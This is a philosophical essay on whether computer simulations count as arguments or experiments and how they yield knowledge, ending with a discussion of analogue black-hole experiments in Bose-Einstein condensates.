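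Winsberg and Arnold are closer than this exchange suggests. Winsberg is right that the theory of fluids does not contain the result of the red giant simulation, because the improvised factor is not part of the theory. Arnold can count the factor as one more assumption, but then we need a reason to believe such assumptions, which is awkward when they are useful but false. Beisbart suggests reading them as claims that the target system behaves "as if" they were true. For example, cosmologists compute how matter gathers into galaxies by following artificial particles that nobody believes exist. The premise would be that real matter is distributed as if those particles had produced it.

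Often the best reason to accept such a premise is that earlier runs based on it matched what astronomers saw. In that case the premises and the results support each other. This support still comes from observation and inference, so it does not add a third source of knowledge. But it means that a single run, written out as a deduction, leaves out much of what supports its conclusion. Beisbart admits this gap and sets validation aside, though he expects that most of it is inference too.

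### Who does the reasoning?

Beisbart's other claim, that running the program amounts to going through the argument, is harder to defend. The scientist does not think through the steps, and Beisbart does not want to assume that computers think. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the body. In their example, a man called Otto cannot remember a museum's address but always carries a notebook that contains it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Beisbart likewise treats the scientist and the computer as a single reasoner, which forms a new belief based on earlier ones each time the program updates a variable. The scientist remains essential because the numbers in the machine are about a storm or a pendulum only if she takes them to be.

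Buzzoni objects that this undermines Beisbart's own distinction between simulation and experiment. If a computer can be part of a mind, so can laboratory equipment, and then experiments would also take place inside the extended mind. But Beisbart and Norton's distinction does not depend on where the mind ends. A Geiger counter that was part of a physicist's mind would still respond to a radioactive source, much as her eyes respond to light, while a computer simulating a storm would not respond to the storm.

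Beisbart concedes that his claim may hold only if we stretch the ordinary notion of reasoning a little. He could give up the claim without much loss, because if we can write out an argument that supports the result as well as the run does, we know where the content of the result came from, whoever or whatever does the reasoning.

### Rounding errors and unread steps

Because computers round, a machine may add 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ and return 10¹⁰. The printed numbers therefore differ slightly from those the premises imply, and treating them as exact contradicts the premises. Beisbart proposes concluding only that the angle is approximately what the computer printed.

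The weaker conclusion follows only if the rounding errors stay small, and Beisbart notes that scientists can often only estimate them. These errors hardly matter for the student's pendulum. But the motion of Beisbart's piece of gum is chaotic for some strengths of the push, which means that tiny differences grow very fast. An error in the sixteenth digit that doubled every second would reach the first digit in under a minute. After that, the printed angle would not follow from the premises even approximately. A scientist might still draw conclusions about the average size of the swings, but would need a separate reason to think that rounding does not affect it. This is a real problem for the claim that a run is a valid deduction, but less so for the claim that it is an inference, because Beisbart and Norton also count strong inductive reasoning as inference.

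Another objection is that people must be able to follow an argument, and nobody can read through the billions of steps in a large simulation. Beisbart and Norton answer that an argument only has to obey the rules of logic, and they point to mathematics. In 2005 Thomas Hales published a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on a computer to solve about 100,000 problems. Twelve referees spent four years on it and could not confirm that all of it was correct. In 2014 Hales and his colleagues finished a version that proof-checking software had verified. The original proof had therefore been valid in its essentials, even though nobody could check it by reading.

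Beisbart (2018), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, adds a further reply. Scientists usually believe a simulation's output because they trust the assumptions behind it. That trust can carry over to the output only if the output follows from the assumptions, so scientists who reason this way already treat the run as an argument, whether or not they can read the steps. (Buzzoni reports that Beisbart had given up the argument view by then, but the 2018 paper still describes runs without random elements as deductive arguments.)

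This reply identifies what scientists have to assume but doesn't explain why they are entitled to assume it. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that if nobody can survey the computation, trust in the results has to come from procedures outside the simulation. This may also be the best way to understand Florian Boge's objection in *Why computer simulations are not inferences* (2018). Boge grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments but denies that they share the pragmatics or epistemology of arguments.

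Simulations differ from arguments in their pragmatics, which is roughly what people do with them. People usually put forward an argument to convince someone who can see how the conclusion follows, but they don't present a simulation's updates, which may number a billion, for that purpose. Beisbart and Norton can accept this difference, since they claim only that simulations and arguments yield knowledge in the same way.

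The point about epistemology matters more. Someone who follows a short proof can check each step herself, but someone who reads a simulation's output has to believe that the machine carried out the steps correctly. Her reasons include experience with computers, such as test runs and the record of similar machines, and these reasons are not among the premises about the pendulum or the storm. Beisbart and Norton point out that a hardware fault can also spoil an ordinary computer sum, and that nobody calls the sum an experiment on the processor. They are right that depending on hardware does not turn a calculation into an experiment, but relying on a machine is still different from following a proof, even when both lead to the same conclusion. The argument view is therefore more convincing about where the content of a simulation result comes from than about what entitles a person to believe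 it. Boge instead concludes that simulations are best seen as an unusual kind of experiment.

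## Running a simulation as doing an experiment

Many scientists already talk the way Boge recommends, calling simulations computer experiments, numerical experiments or experiments in silico. They also use simulations much as they would use experiments. An engineer can use the traffic simulation TRANSIMS to add cars to a city and see where jams form. In 2015 the neuroscientists Lim and colleagues plotted the firing rates of simulated neurons next to those of real ones, in the same kind of graph. Philosophers who hold the identity thesis take this talk literally and say that computer simulations are experiments. If they are right, there may be no special puzzle about how simulations produce knowledge, since everyone agrees that experiments do.

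The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identity thesis, that simulations are experiments, from the epistemological dependence thesis, that their being experiments would be a reason to think they can justify belief in a hypothesis. In the weak version of the dependence thesis, it would be a good reason. In stronger versions, it would be the best reason or the only one. Someone could accept the identity thesis and reject dependence, for example by arguing that a simulation is an experiment on a computer but that we believe its results because we trust the equations. Someone who accepted the strongest dependence thesis and rejected the identity thesis would have to conclude that simulations cannot justify belief in any hypothesis.

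Beisbart takes the identity thesis to mean that every simulation includes an experiment. It cannot mean that simulation and experiment are the same activity, because people experimented for centuries without computers. An experiment must be performed on something, and the only plausible candidates are the computer and the target system.

### From water wheels to computers

Winsberg (2003), in *Simulated Experiments*, describes how R. I. G. Hughes arrived at the identity thesis in 1999 by a series of small steps. Engineers experiment on a model water wheel to learn about water wheels in general. Physicists can also experiment on an electric circuit to learn about a weight bouncing on a spring, because the two obey equations of the same form. For the weight, the equation is

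m d²x/dt² + c dx/dt + kx = 0

where x is the weight's distance from its resting point, m its mass, c the strength of the friction and k the stiffness of the spring. For a circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, it is

L d²q/dt² + R dq/dt + q/C = 0

where q is the charge on the capacitor, L the inductance of the coil, R the resistance and C the capacitance. If L, R and 1/C are in the same proportions as m, c and k, the charge rises and falls exactly as the weight does. This is an analogue simulation. Hughes's next example is a machine made of many cells that change state depending on their neighbours, which scientists study to learn about systems with the same symmetries and connections. From there it seems a small step to an ordinary computer running a program that simulates a complex system, and Hughes saw no reason to resist taking it.

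The charge in the circuit obeys the same equation as the weight on the spring, so a physicist can measure the charge to learn how the weight would move, without solving anything. But the voltages in a digital computer switch between two levels rather than rising and falling like the weight. Only the numbers that those levels encode follow the equation, because a programmer has arranged for them to do so.

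The Stanford Encyclopedia reads Hughes as implicitly supporting a strong form of the dependence thesis. But Hughes also wrote that without other data we can never evaluate the information simulation experiments provide, and that they may describe a merely possible world or even an impossible one. That sounds more like a warning against relying on a simulation just because it is an experiment.

### Norton and Suppe's conditions

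Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe went further in a 2001 defence of atmospheric modelling, calling simulation modelling "just another form of experimentation" and arguing that simulations can justify belief because they are experiments. (Stephen Norton is not John D. Norton, Beisbart's co-author.) On their account, a simulation is valid when certain formal relations hold between the physical system, a base model of it, and the computer running the program. Scientists can then use the simulation to detect real phenomena, much as they use a thermometer.

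The relation they rely on is called realisation. In Winsberg's summary, one system realises another if we can match every state of the second with a state of the first in a way that preserves behaviour. Several states of the second may share a match. For the student's pendulum, states of the real bob that differ only in its temperature would all match the same angle and speed in the program. Let h be the rule that turns a state s of the real pendulum into the program's numbers, F(s) the state of the real pendulum a hundredth of a second later, and G one step of the program. Behaviour is preserved if

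h(F(s)) = G(h(s))

Letting the bob swing and then recording its numbers must give the same result as recording the numbers first and then running the program for one step. If this were always true, reading the computer's output would be as good as measuring the pendulum.

The student's program fails this test at the first step. In the first hundredth of a second, a bob released at 60 degrees falls by about 0.000425 radians. The student's first rule leaves the angle unchanged and the second lowers it by 0.00085 radians, so their errors are about equal in size and opposite in direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the conditions much too strict and says that few real simulations are likely to meet them, because simulation nearly always involves idealisation and approximation.

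Norton and Suppe could ask for an approximate match instead. Scientists would then need to know how close the match is and which results it affects. Winsberg points out that scientists often trust the general features of a result, such as the jet stream in Phillips's simplified atmosphere, without supposing that the simulation mimics any system perfectly.

Winsberg also has an objection that would apply even if the conditions were looser. Hughes, Norton and Suppe all begin with a program that mimics the target system and place the experiment after that point, but whether the program mimics the target is what we want to know. Winsberg compares this to a remark of Wittgenstein's about using a painting as a mirror. A portrait shows your posture correctly if you happen to be sitting the same way, but you have to know how you are sitting before you can use it as a mirror. Scientists simulate storms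 partly because they have few measurements from inside them, so they cannot first check that the simulation matches the storm. This is a strong objection to the dependence thesis, because most of the justification has to be in place before the supposed experiment begins. It leaves open whether a simulation is an experiment of some kind.

### Does the scientist experiment on the computer?

Wendy Parker held in 2009 that a simulation study is "an experiment in which the system intervened on is a programmed digital computer". The scientist gives the machine a program and some starting values, and observes what it does. Parker does not assume that the program matches its target, so whether the result also holds for a storm, for example, is a separate question, as it is when engineers test a model wing in a wind tunnel. Parker thinks philosophers will misunderstand how simulations produce knowledge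 if they forget that the computer is a physical thing. Hardware can fail, and scientists who change machines may have to change their programs too.

Beisbart tests this claim against three conditions. A person experiments on something, X, only if:

- she intervenes on X;
- she observes X;
- she does both mainly to find out how X behaves and reacts to the intervention.

X has to be the same in every condition. An astronomer who points a telescope at a star intervenes on the telescope but observes the star, so she is not experimenting on either. The third condition excludes ordinary craft work. A potter handles clay and watches it closely, but normally only to shape the pot. If she were testing a new kind of clay to see how it behaves, she would be experimenting. Parker also thinks that experiments require intervention and observation, so she and Beisbart are not just using the word "experiment"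 differently.

Beisbart's main objection is that the scientist does not observe the computer. To observe it in the relevant sense, she must observe that something is true of it. If the machine prints "1.2" as the surface temperature of a simulated star, in some unit, she learns something about the simulated star. A thermometer might print the temperature of a room every ten minutes. Someone reading the printout can say she has observed the temperature at noon, because the room's temperature caused the mark and she knows how to read it. Voltages in the computer's circuits likewise caused the "1.2", but most scientists could not say which ones.

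A defender of Parker could answer that the printout is itself part of the machine, so reading it counts as observing the machine. Beisbart therefore imagines a scientist who submits her program to a network, which assigns it at random to one of many computers. The results appear on her desk, and she never finds out which computer produced them. It seems odd to say that she observed that computer or deliberately intervened on it. One could call the whole network the hardware, but Beisbart thinks the only reason to do so would be to save the thesis. In some large simulations, one machine takes in the starting values and another delivers the results, so the scientist may intervene on one object and observe another.

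The network example is less damaging to Parker than Beisbart suggests. A chemist can learn a lot about a sample with a coded label without knowing where it came from. Similarly, the scientist learns that whichever computer ran her program printed "1.2", which is a fact about a programmed computer. But this fact hardly interests her, because any other working computer would have printed practically the same number. If a fault had made hers print something quite different, she would have thrown the run away. A chemist whose sample behaves unexpectedly, by contrast, has discovered something if her equipment is working properly.

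Beisbart agrees with Parker that hardware faults matter but, as in his paper with John D. Norton, does not think they turn a computation into an experiment. He accepts that some people do experiment on computers, for instance by running programs that test how accurately a machine calculates, but he doubts that these experiments are simulations, because their purpose is to learn about the machine.

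### Does the scientist experiment on the target system?

The other possibility is that a scientist who simulates a storm is experimenting on the storm. Beisbart finds something close to this view in the work of Margaret Morrison, who argues that some simulations are measurements. But it is hard to defend the general claim that simulations are experiments on the systems they represent, because changing the wind speed in a program does not change the wind anywhere, and the scientist watches the program's output rather than the storm. Many simulations start from real weather records, but somebody made those observations before the run began.

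Beisbart adds a less obvious objection, which develops ideas from Arnold and from Mary Morgan's work on surprise in economics. Kant compared experimenters to a judge who compels witnesses to answer his questions. If the judge's question already settles the answer, the witness has nothing to contribute. Beisbart calls an inquiry over-controlled if the assumptions needed to set it up logically imply its result. Even in a deterministic world, where an experiment's set-up and the laws of nature causally determine the result, the experimenter's assumptions about the set-up do not logically imply it.

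His example is the experiment of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, who in 1887 tested whether the earth moves through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves back and forth along paths at right angles, and brought them together again to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If the earth was moving through the ether at speed v, turning the apparatus by 90 degrees should have shifted the pattern by about

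2Lv²/(λc²)

fringes, where L is now the length of each path, λ the wavelength of the light and c the speed of light. The paths were about 11 metres long and the wavelength about 0.00055 millimetres. The earth travels around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, which gives a shift of 0.4 of a fringe. Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of that.

To simulate the Michelson-Morley experiment, a programmer has to enter a value for v, the Earth's speed through the ether. The program returns a shift of 0.4 fringes if she enters 30 kilometres per second, and no shift if she enters zero. Running it will not help her decide which value to enter. Michelson and Morley also made many assumptions, such as how light and mirrors behave, but none of these implied what they would see.

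One objection is that some real experiments also seem to be over-controlled. Physicists are confident that the Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of water, but usually cannot solve them. If they pour water through an oddly shaped pipe to see what happens, their existing beliefs already imply the result, as in a simulation. Beisbart replies that they do not need this belief to do the experiment, since they could pour the water through the pipe without having heard of the equations. The student's pendulum supports this reply. She could time the real bob's swing from 60 degrees without knowing Newton's mechanics, but her program cannot compute the swing without Newton's equation.

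Wind tunnels are a harder case, because von Neumann described engineers as using them to solve equations. An engineer who does this must know which equations the air obeys, or she cannot interpret her measurement as a solution. Beisbart suggests either that this is not really an experiment, or that the engineer needs the equations only for an inference she draws afterwards. The second answer is better. If the equations were wrong, she would still have measured the force on the model wing correctly, and her only mistake would be calling it a solution. A scientist whose simulation uses the wrong equations has no such measurement.

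Beisbart admits that it may be impossible to say precisely which assumptions an experiment needs, and doesn't rest the whole case on over-control. Still, over-control explains an important limit on what simulations can do. A cosmologist may simulate the growth of galaxies, find that the result looks nothing like the real universe, and reject one of her assumptions about the early distribution of matter. The simulation showed her what the assumptions implied, but she could reject one of them only because astronomers had observed the real universe. The result of a Michelson-Morley experiment, by contrast, can itself count against a set of assumptions.

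### What the machine's states mean

Anouk Barberousse, Sara Franceschelli and Cyrille Imbert concluded in 2009 that the physical nature of the computer does not explain how simulations inform us about the world. On their view, the output is informative about a star, for example, because of the meaning scientists give to the machine's states, not because of the physics of those states. Beisbart reports that they think people observe a running computer as a "symbolic system", not as a physical one.

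What a computer's physical state represents depends on how a program or a person interprets it. In a common format, a computer stores 1.2 as a row of 32 ones and zeros. If a program reads the same row as a whole number, it stands for 1,067,030,938. The voltages are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them alone which number was meant, or whether it was a temperature or a distance. Conversely, two computers with quite different circuits can both store 1.2 and give the same simulated star.

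Hughes's electric circuit is different in this respect. A physicist still has to decide that charge will stand for the position of the weight, but after that the behaviour of the charge determines the answer. Engineers design a digital computer's circuits so that their physical details don't affect the answer as long as the circuits work properly. So the physics of the computer matters for whether the scientist can rely on it, as Parker says, but it contributes almost nothing to what the scientist learns about the star from the result.

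Beisbart makes a similar point against the dependence thesis by imagining a mathematical genius who can do any calculation in a few milliseconds and is prone to the same kinds of error as a computer. Scientists could give her the program and the starting values and use her answers exactly as they use a computer's, with the same reasons to trust them and the same worries. But she would only be calculating, not experimenting on a computer, on the target system or on her own brain. So if her answers can justify a belief about a storm, it isn't because they are experimental results, and the same is true of the computer's answers.

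A defender of the dependence thesis could insist that consulting the genius is an experiment on her. If so, asking an accountant to add up a column of figures is also an experiment, and calling simulations experiments no longer explains why we can learn about the world from them. The thought experiment is therefore a stronger objection to the thesis than the dispute about hardware. Even if Parker is right that a simulation study is an experiment on a computer, that is not why it can justify beliefs about storms or stars.

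### Modelled experiments and surrogate experiments

If simulations are not experiments, the similarities between the two still need explaining. Beisbart proposes that simulations can model possible experiments, and that many do. The simulated system stands for the real one. When an engineer adds cars to a traffic simulation, this stands for an intervention that a city could in principle carry out, and watching the screen stands for observing the streets. Beisbart calls these acts quasi-intervention and quasi-observation. The modelled experiment may even be one that no human could carry out, as when a cosmologist varies the early distribution of matter.

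Beisbart proposes that simulations are modelled experiments. A model of an experiment is not itself an experiment, so he can say that simulations are over-controlled and experiments are not. The proposal also explains why simulators and experimenters analyse their results in similar ways, although Beisbart admits that this explanation isn't fully independent, because the proposal already assumes some of the similarities. It fits some simulations better than others. A forecaster who enters this morning's weather is trying to describe the atmosphere as it is and is not free to choose other starting values, so the forecast simulation is a modelled experiment only in a very thin sense.

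On this view, a simulation can replace an experiment if it models the experiment faithfully. Scientists still need reasons to think that it does, and calling the simulation a modelled experiment does not provide them. Beisbart accepts this and relies on validation to provide those reasons.

Boge stays closer to the identity thesis. Boge's *Why computer simulations are not inferences* describes simulations as surrogate experiments, which scientists knowingly carry out "on the wrong kind of system" because that system is connected to the right one in a way they can exploit. Boge objects that Beisbart draws an arbitrary line between computer simulations and other kinds. According to Beisbart, a physicist who uses an electric circuit to study the flow of a fluid models an experiment on the fluid by doing a real experiment on the circuit, whereas a physicist who uses a digital computer models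 the experiment on the fluid without doing a real one on anything.

A good reason for drawing the line there is that the physicist with the circuit has to measure a current whose behaviour depends on the circuit, so the measurement may show that she has misjudged it. With a digital computer, she relies on the machine to follow the rules she gave it, and it is no use to her if it does anything else. Anyone who prefers Boge's description has to say what she learns about the computer and then applies to the fluid. If she learns only what her program implies, Boge's surrogate experiment is hard to distinguish from the long inference that Beisbart and Norton describe.

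## Whether it matters what the studied object is made of

Many experimenters knowingly work on the wrong kind of system, as Boge says simulators do. Medical researchers test new drugs on mice before giving them to patients, oceanographers study currents in tanks, and economists watch students trade in a classroom to learn about markets. In *A tale of two methods*, Winsberg (2008) imagines two physicists who want to understand the supersonic jets of gas that form near black holes. One sends a shock wave through a tank of fluid containing bubbles of gas. The other programs a computer simulation based on the theory of fluids. Neither can experiment on an actual jet, so each needs an argument that her findings also hold for jets.

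Philosophers distinguish the object, which an investigator manipulates, from the target system, which the investigator wants to learn about. An experiment has internal validity if it reveals something true of the object, and external validity to the extent that the result also holds for the target. A test can prove that a drug cured mice even if the drug would not cure people. The social scientists Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch overlooked this distinction when they wrote in 1999 that an experimenter controls "the actual object of interest" while a simulator experiments with a model. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on how well the iron in the Earth's core conducts heat. The experimenters squeezed iron samples in a diamond anvil and heated them with a laser to match the pressures and temperatures inside planets.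 They still needed a reason to extend the result from the samples to the core.

Beisbart objects that this further inference is not part of the experiment, and notes that Michelson and Morley made no such inference. This is a reasonable way to decide where an experiment ends. But neither the physicist with the tank nor the physicist with the computer can say anything about jets until she has made the inference.

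### The same stuff and the same causes

In 2002 the philosopher Francesco Guala, following a suggestion by Herbert Simon, proposed a way to distinguish experiments from simulations even when both study a stand-in for the target. In an experiment, the object has a "deep, material" similarity to the target, so the same material causes are at work in both. In a simulation, the similarity is only formal, meaning that the object and the target share a mathematical structure. The tank and the jet both contain fluids that flow past each other at supersonic speeds, whereas the computer contains no such fluids. Guala thought that an experimenter who can build her object from materials that closely resemble the target's parts does not need to write down all the equations that govern the target.

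Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, goes further and argues that shared materials make experiments a better guide to the world. The paper compares experiments with mathematical models in economics, but Morgan had made a similar claim about simulations in 2003. One of her examples is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. Chamberlin gave each student a card limiting the price at which they could buy or sell, and let them bargain. The limits came from a model of supply and demand, which also predicted the outcome. The students traded more than the model predicted, at a lower average price. A mathematical model would have included only the motives Chamberlin thought of, but the students were people making economic decisions, as professional traders are, so whatever caused the difference may also affect real markets.

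Morgan does not think shared materials are always enough. If the rules of a classroom market leave the students no real choice, they will behave as the theory says, and it no longer matters that they are human. She also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Rom Harré. A laboratory colony of fruit flies is a tame version of a wild population, so conclusions about wild flies are fairly safe. A particle collider helps produce events that do not occur in that form without it, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about nature.

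Winsberg raises two problems for Guala's definition and credits both to Wendy Parker. The first is that engineers often simulate new silicon devices on computers whose processors are also silicon. The computer and the device share a material and some physical causes, so the simulation seems to count as an experiment under Guala's definition. But the program would run equally well on a gallium arsenide processor, so the engineers' trust in the result does not depend on the shared silicon.

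The second problem is that Guala's definition makes success part of being an experiment. Galileo argued that a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, and that a weight dropped from a tower would likewise land at its base on a turning Earth. A critic could doubt that the same causes act on a moving ship and on a rotating planet. Under Guala's definition, Galileo and the critic would have to settle that question before they could know whether the ship study was an experiment. Similarly, if a drug test on mice misled doctors because the relevant causes differ in mice and people, it would turn out not to have been an experiment.

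### Relevant similarity

Parker suggested instead that experimenters aim for relevant material similarities and simulators for relevant formal ones, which deals with both the silicon and the ship cases. But Parker's main point is that relevance matters more than material. An inference from object to target is good if the two are alike in the respects that bear on the question, and being made of the same material is only one way they can be.

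Parker uses weather forecasting as a test case. Someone who wants to know tomorrow's temperature could build a small atmosphere out of real air and water, but a computer forecast would be a much better guide because it accounts for this morning's winds, the mountains and the Earth's rotation. Morgan could fairly reply that the small atmosphere lacks some of the causes at work in the real one, so it is not materially similar in her sense. But scientists would then have to know which causes matter before they could say whether the material gives them an advantage, and this is close to Parker's own view.

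Studying an object made of the same material as the target helps most when nobody knows which causes matter. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, gives the example of a new drug combination, which is better tested on mice or volunteers than on a simulated body because scientists do not yet understand its effects well enough to simulate them.

Parker also defines a simulation as a sequence of states that represents another sequence of states. Under this definition and Parker's definition of an experiment as intervention and observation, both of Winsberg's physicists are simulating and experimenting. The flow in the tank simulates the jet, and the physicist experiments on the tank. Winsberg finds the definitions useful, but they do not distinguish the two physicists. The definition of simulation also excludes many Monte Carlo runs that scientists call simulations,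 because the program's state partway through a run need not match any state of the target.

### How investigators argue from object to target

Winsberg doubts that two physical things can have a formal similarity at all. With enough ingenuity, one can find a matching structure in any two complicated objects, so people are actually comparing their best models of the objects. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, disagrees because a wooden camshaft clearly has the same form as a steel one. But anyone can see and measure the shape of a camshaft. A vat of fluid does not visibly resemble a black hole, and physicists think the two are alike only because of the equations they use to describe them.

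Winsberg therefore looks at how investigators justify using one thing to learn about another. The physicist with the tank argues that her fluids and the jet are the same kind of system. The physicist with the computer argues that she knows how to build good models of jets. Winsberg calls the knowledge she relies on "principles for model building", and lists three sorts:

- theory, in this case the theory of fluids;
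- physical intuition, such as the assumption that a river's flow stays close to a steady state;
- computational tricks that have worked before, such as artificial viscosity.

Experimenters use models too, but mainly models of the object they are studying, which help them defend internal validity by showing that nothing from outside has disturbed the object. Simulators use models of the target to defend external validity. Winsberg quotes the meteorologist George Platzman, who said at a 1960 conference in Tokyo that computers suit systems whose workings we understand fairly well, and that experiments are very effective for other systems.

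On this account, neither method is better in general. A careful simulation of the planets, calculated from Newton's laws, supports firmer conclusions about their orbits than almost any experiment Winsberg can imagine. Experiments still come first in one sense, because scientists trust principles for building models only after testing them against experiments and observations. Winsberg also uses the account to explain why so many people place simulation between theory and experiment. Simulators use a physical object to stand in for the target, as experimenters do, but in the physical sciences they justify this with principles that are close to theory. If that is right, placing simulation "between" the two describes how simulators argue and does not identify a further source of knowledge.

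Winsberg's account also misclassifies some cases. When scientists compute what a model predicts in order to test the model, he is inclined not to call this genuine simulation. That would exclude the run that led Beisbart's cosmologist to reject an assumption about the early universe. The physicist with the tank is a different problem. A jet is vastly larger than her tank, so it isn't enough that both contain fluid. She has to use the equations of fluid flow to work out which ratios matter, such as the speed of the flow to the speed of sound, and show that these are similar in both. If she defends her result with a model of the target, she counts as a simulator by Winsberg's criterion, and so does an engineer who does the same with a small wing in a wind tunnel. The difference Winsberg has found is real, but it is one of degree, because most arguments from a stand-in rely partly on likeness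 of kind and partly on a model of the target.

### Black holes made of sound

Analogue simulations of black holes are hard to classify, because physicists measure a real system that has almost no material similarity to its target. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint heat radiation, which astronomers have not detected. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and the microwaves that fill space, at 2.7 degrees, would drown out its radiation.

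In 1981 the physicist William Unruh showed that the key steps of Hawking's calculation also apply to sound in a moving fluid. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) illustrates this with a bathtub that has a loudspeaker under the drain. If the water runs down the drain faster than sound can travel up through it, no sound gets out. Physicists call this a dumb hole, where "dumb" means "mute".

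In a simplified version with motion along one line, the equation for the sound is

(∂ₜ + ∂ₓv)(∂ₜ + v∂ₓ)φ = c²∂ₓ²φ

Here φ describes the sound wave, v is the fluid's velocity at each point, c is the speed of sound, and ∂ₜ and ∂ₓ are rates of change in time and space. Light near a black hole obeys an equation of the same form, in which c is the speed of light and v is the velocity of something that has fallen freely from far away. In both cases there is a horizon where the inward speed reaches c, and waves from beyond it cannot escape.

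Just outside the horizon, a wave trying to get out makes very slow progress, because the inward flow almost cancels its speed. Its net speed is roughly κx, where x is its distance from the horizon and κ measures how quickly the flow changes there. A wave that starts at x₀ is therefore at

x = x₀e^(κt)

after a time t, and its wavelength grows by the same factor. Quantum theory implies that even a silent fluid contains tiny fluctuations. Hawking's calculation, applied to sound, shows that this stretching turns them into pairs of waves. One wave of each pair escapes and the other falls in, and the escaping waves look like heat with a temperature of

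T = ħκ/(2πk)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

Several groups first looked for the effect in tanks of water. According to Crowther and colleagues, the effect appears in water tanks only when experimenters send in waves to trigger it, whereas a black hole would have to radiate spontaneously. Jeff Steinhauer, of the Technion in Israel, used a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum fluid. He swept a sharp step of laser light along a thin cloud of rubidium atoms. Relative to the step, the atoms moved more slowly than sound on one side and faster on the other. In 2016, after 4,600 repetitions, Steinhauer reported that ripples outside the horizon matched partner ripples inside, and that the high-energy pairs were entangled, a link between particles that only quantum theory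 explains. The physicist Ulf Leonhardt disputed the analysis. In 2019, after improving the apparatus and repeating the run 7,400 times, Steinhauer's group measured a temperature of about 0.35 billionths of a degree, which agreed with the prediction from the flow. By the formula above, κ was then about 290 per second, so an escaping wave multiplied its distance from the horizon by 2.7 every 3.5 milliseconds.

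### Can a cold gas confirm anything about black holes?

Steinhauer described the work as experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction. Another physicist, Daniel Harlow, said that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes". They disagree about whether a result in a gas can remove a particular doubt about Hawking's calculation. If waves are stretched as they leave, those that arrive late must have started out extremely short. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the formula implies that anything leaving more than about two thousandths of a second after the hole forms began with a wavelength below 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length. Hawking treated space as smooth, an assumption physicists expect to fail at such lengths. The same problem arises for sound, because a gas does not behave like a smooth fluid at very short wavelengths, yet Steinhauer's gas still appears to radiate.

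In 2017 Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Winsberg argued that a result of this kind can confirm a claim about black holes. Crowther and colleagues quote their argument in full. Applied to the gas, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Physicists have a model of the gas that is adequate for the conditions in the laboratory.
2. They have a model of black holes that is adequate for the conditions they want to know about.
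3. The two models share enough mathematical structure to translate claims about one into claims about the other.
4. Physicists cannot observe whether black holes radiate.
5. They can observe the gas, and it radiates.

From this they infer that black holes radiate too.

Philosophers have usually been wary of such arguments. Mary Hesse thought that an analogy could confirm a hypothesis only if the two things shared some material property. Paul Bartha holds that analogies can make a hypothesis plausible but never confirm it, because scientists already know the similarities. Dardashti and colleagues reply that an analogue experiment produces new evidence. They also rely on universality, the idea that an effect does not depend on a system's small-scale details, rather than on shared mathematics alone. According to *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019), work by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold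 supports universality in this case. Under certain assumptions, the radiation in both fluids and black holes is, to a first approximation, independent of the underlying physics.

Dardashti and colleagues turn this into a calculation about degrees of belief. A simple version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a physicist thinks there is an even chance that universality holds. If it does, she gives the gas a 90 per cent chance of radiating, and black holes the same. If it does not, she gives each a 30 per cent chance. Before the experiment, her probability that black holes radiate is

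0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

When the gas radiates, her confidence in universality rises to 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, and her probability for black holes becomes

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

Success in a second, very different fluid would raise this to 0.84, and in a third to about 0.88. It can never exceed 0.90, however many fluids radiate, because even if universality holds she is not certain that black holes radiate. Dardashti and colleagues prove that a positive result can confirm the claim about black holes in this way, and their model for several kinds of analogue shows the same levelling off. They also prove that physicists learn less from systems whose basic physics they are already confident about. On their account, we should therefore learn less about black holes from a condensate than from superfluid helium-3. This is a slight difficulty for the 2017 argument, which starts by requiring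 a good model of the gas.

Crowther and colleagues reply that the argument begs the question. The second premise is that physicists have an adequate model of black holes, but that model assumes that quantum theory in smoothly curved space applies there and that unknown physics below the Planck length makes no difference. A discovery of Hawking radiation ought to confirm these very assumptions. The objection also applies to the calculation above, which treats universality as a single assumption covering both systems. If the physicist instead thought that the small-scale physics of gases had no bearing on that of space, the experiment would leave her probability for black holes at 0.60.

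Taken literally, the charge is slightly too strong, because the physicist in the example only gives universality an even chance of being true. But she does need a reason to think that either both gases and black holes radiate as predicted or neither does. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) points out that Unruh and Schützhold's result would support this only if we had evidence that black holes meet its conditions. Unruh and Schützhold found reasonable-looking cases in which the radiation differs strongly from Hawking's prediction, and concluded that whether real black holes radiate remains an open question.

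The gas can still test the reasoning that the two cases share. If Hawking's method had contained a hidden mistake, the gas might have failed to radiate. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) notes that future attempts on other platforms may fail. A successful experiment therefore removes one reason to doubt that black holes radiate. Crowther and colleagues go too far in saying that such experiments confirm nothing about black holes, but the experiments add little support for anyone who already trusted the calculation.

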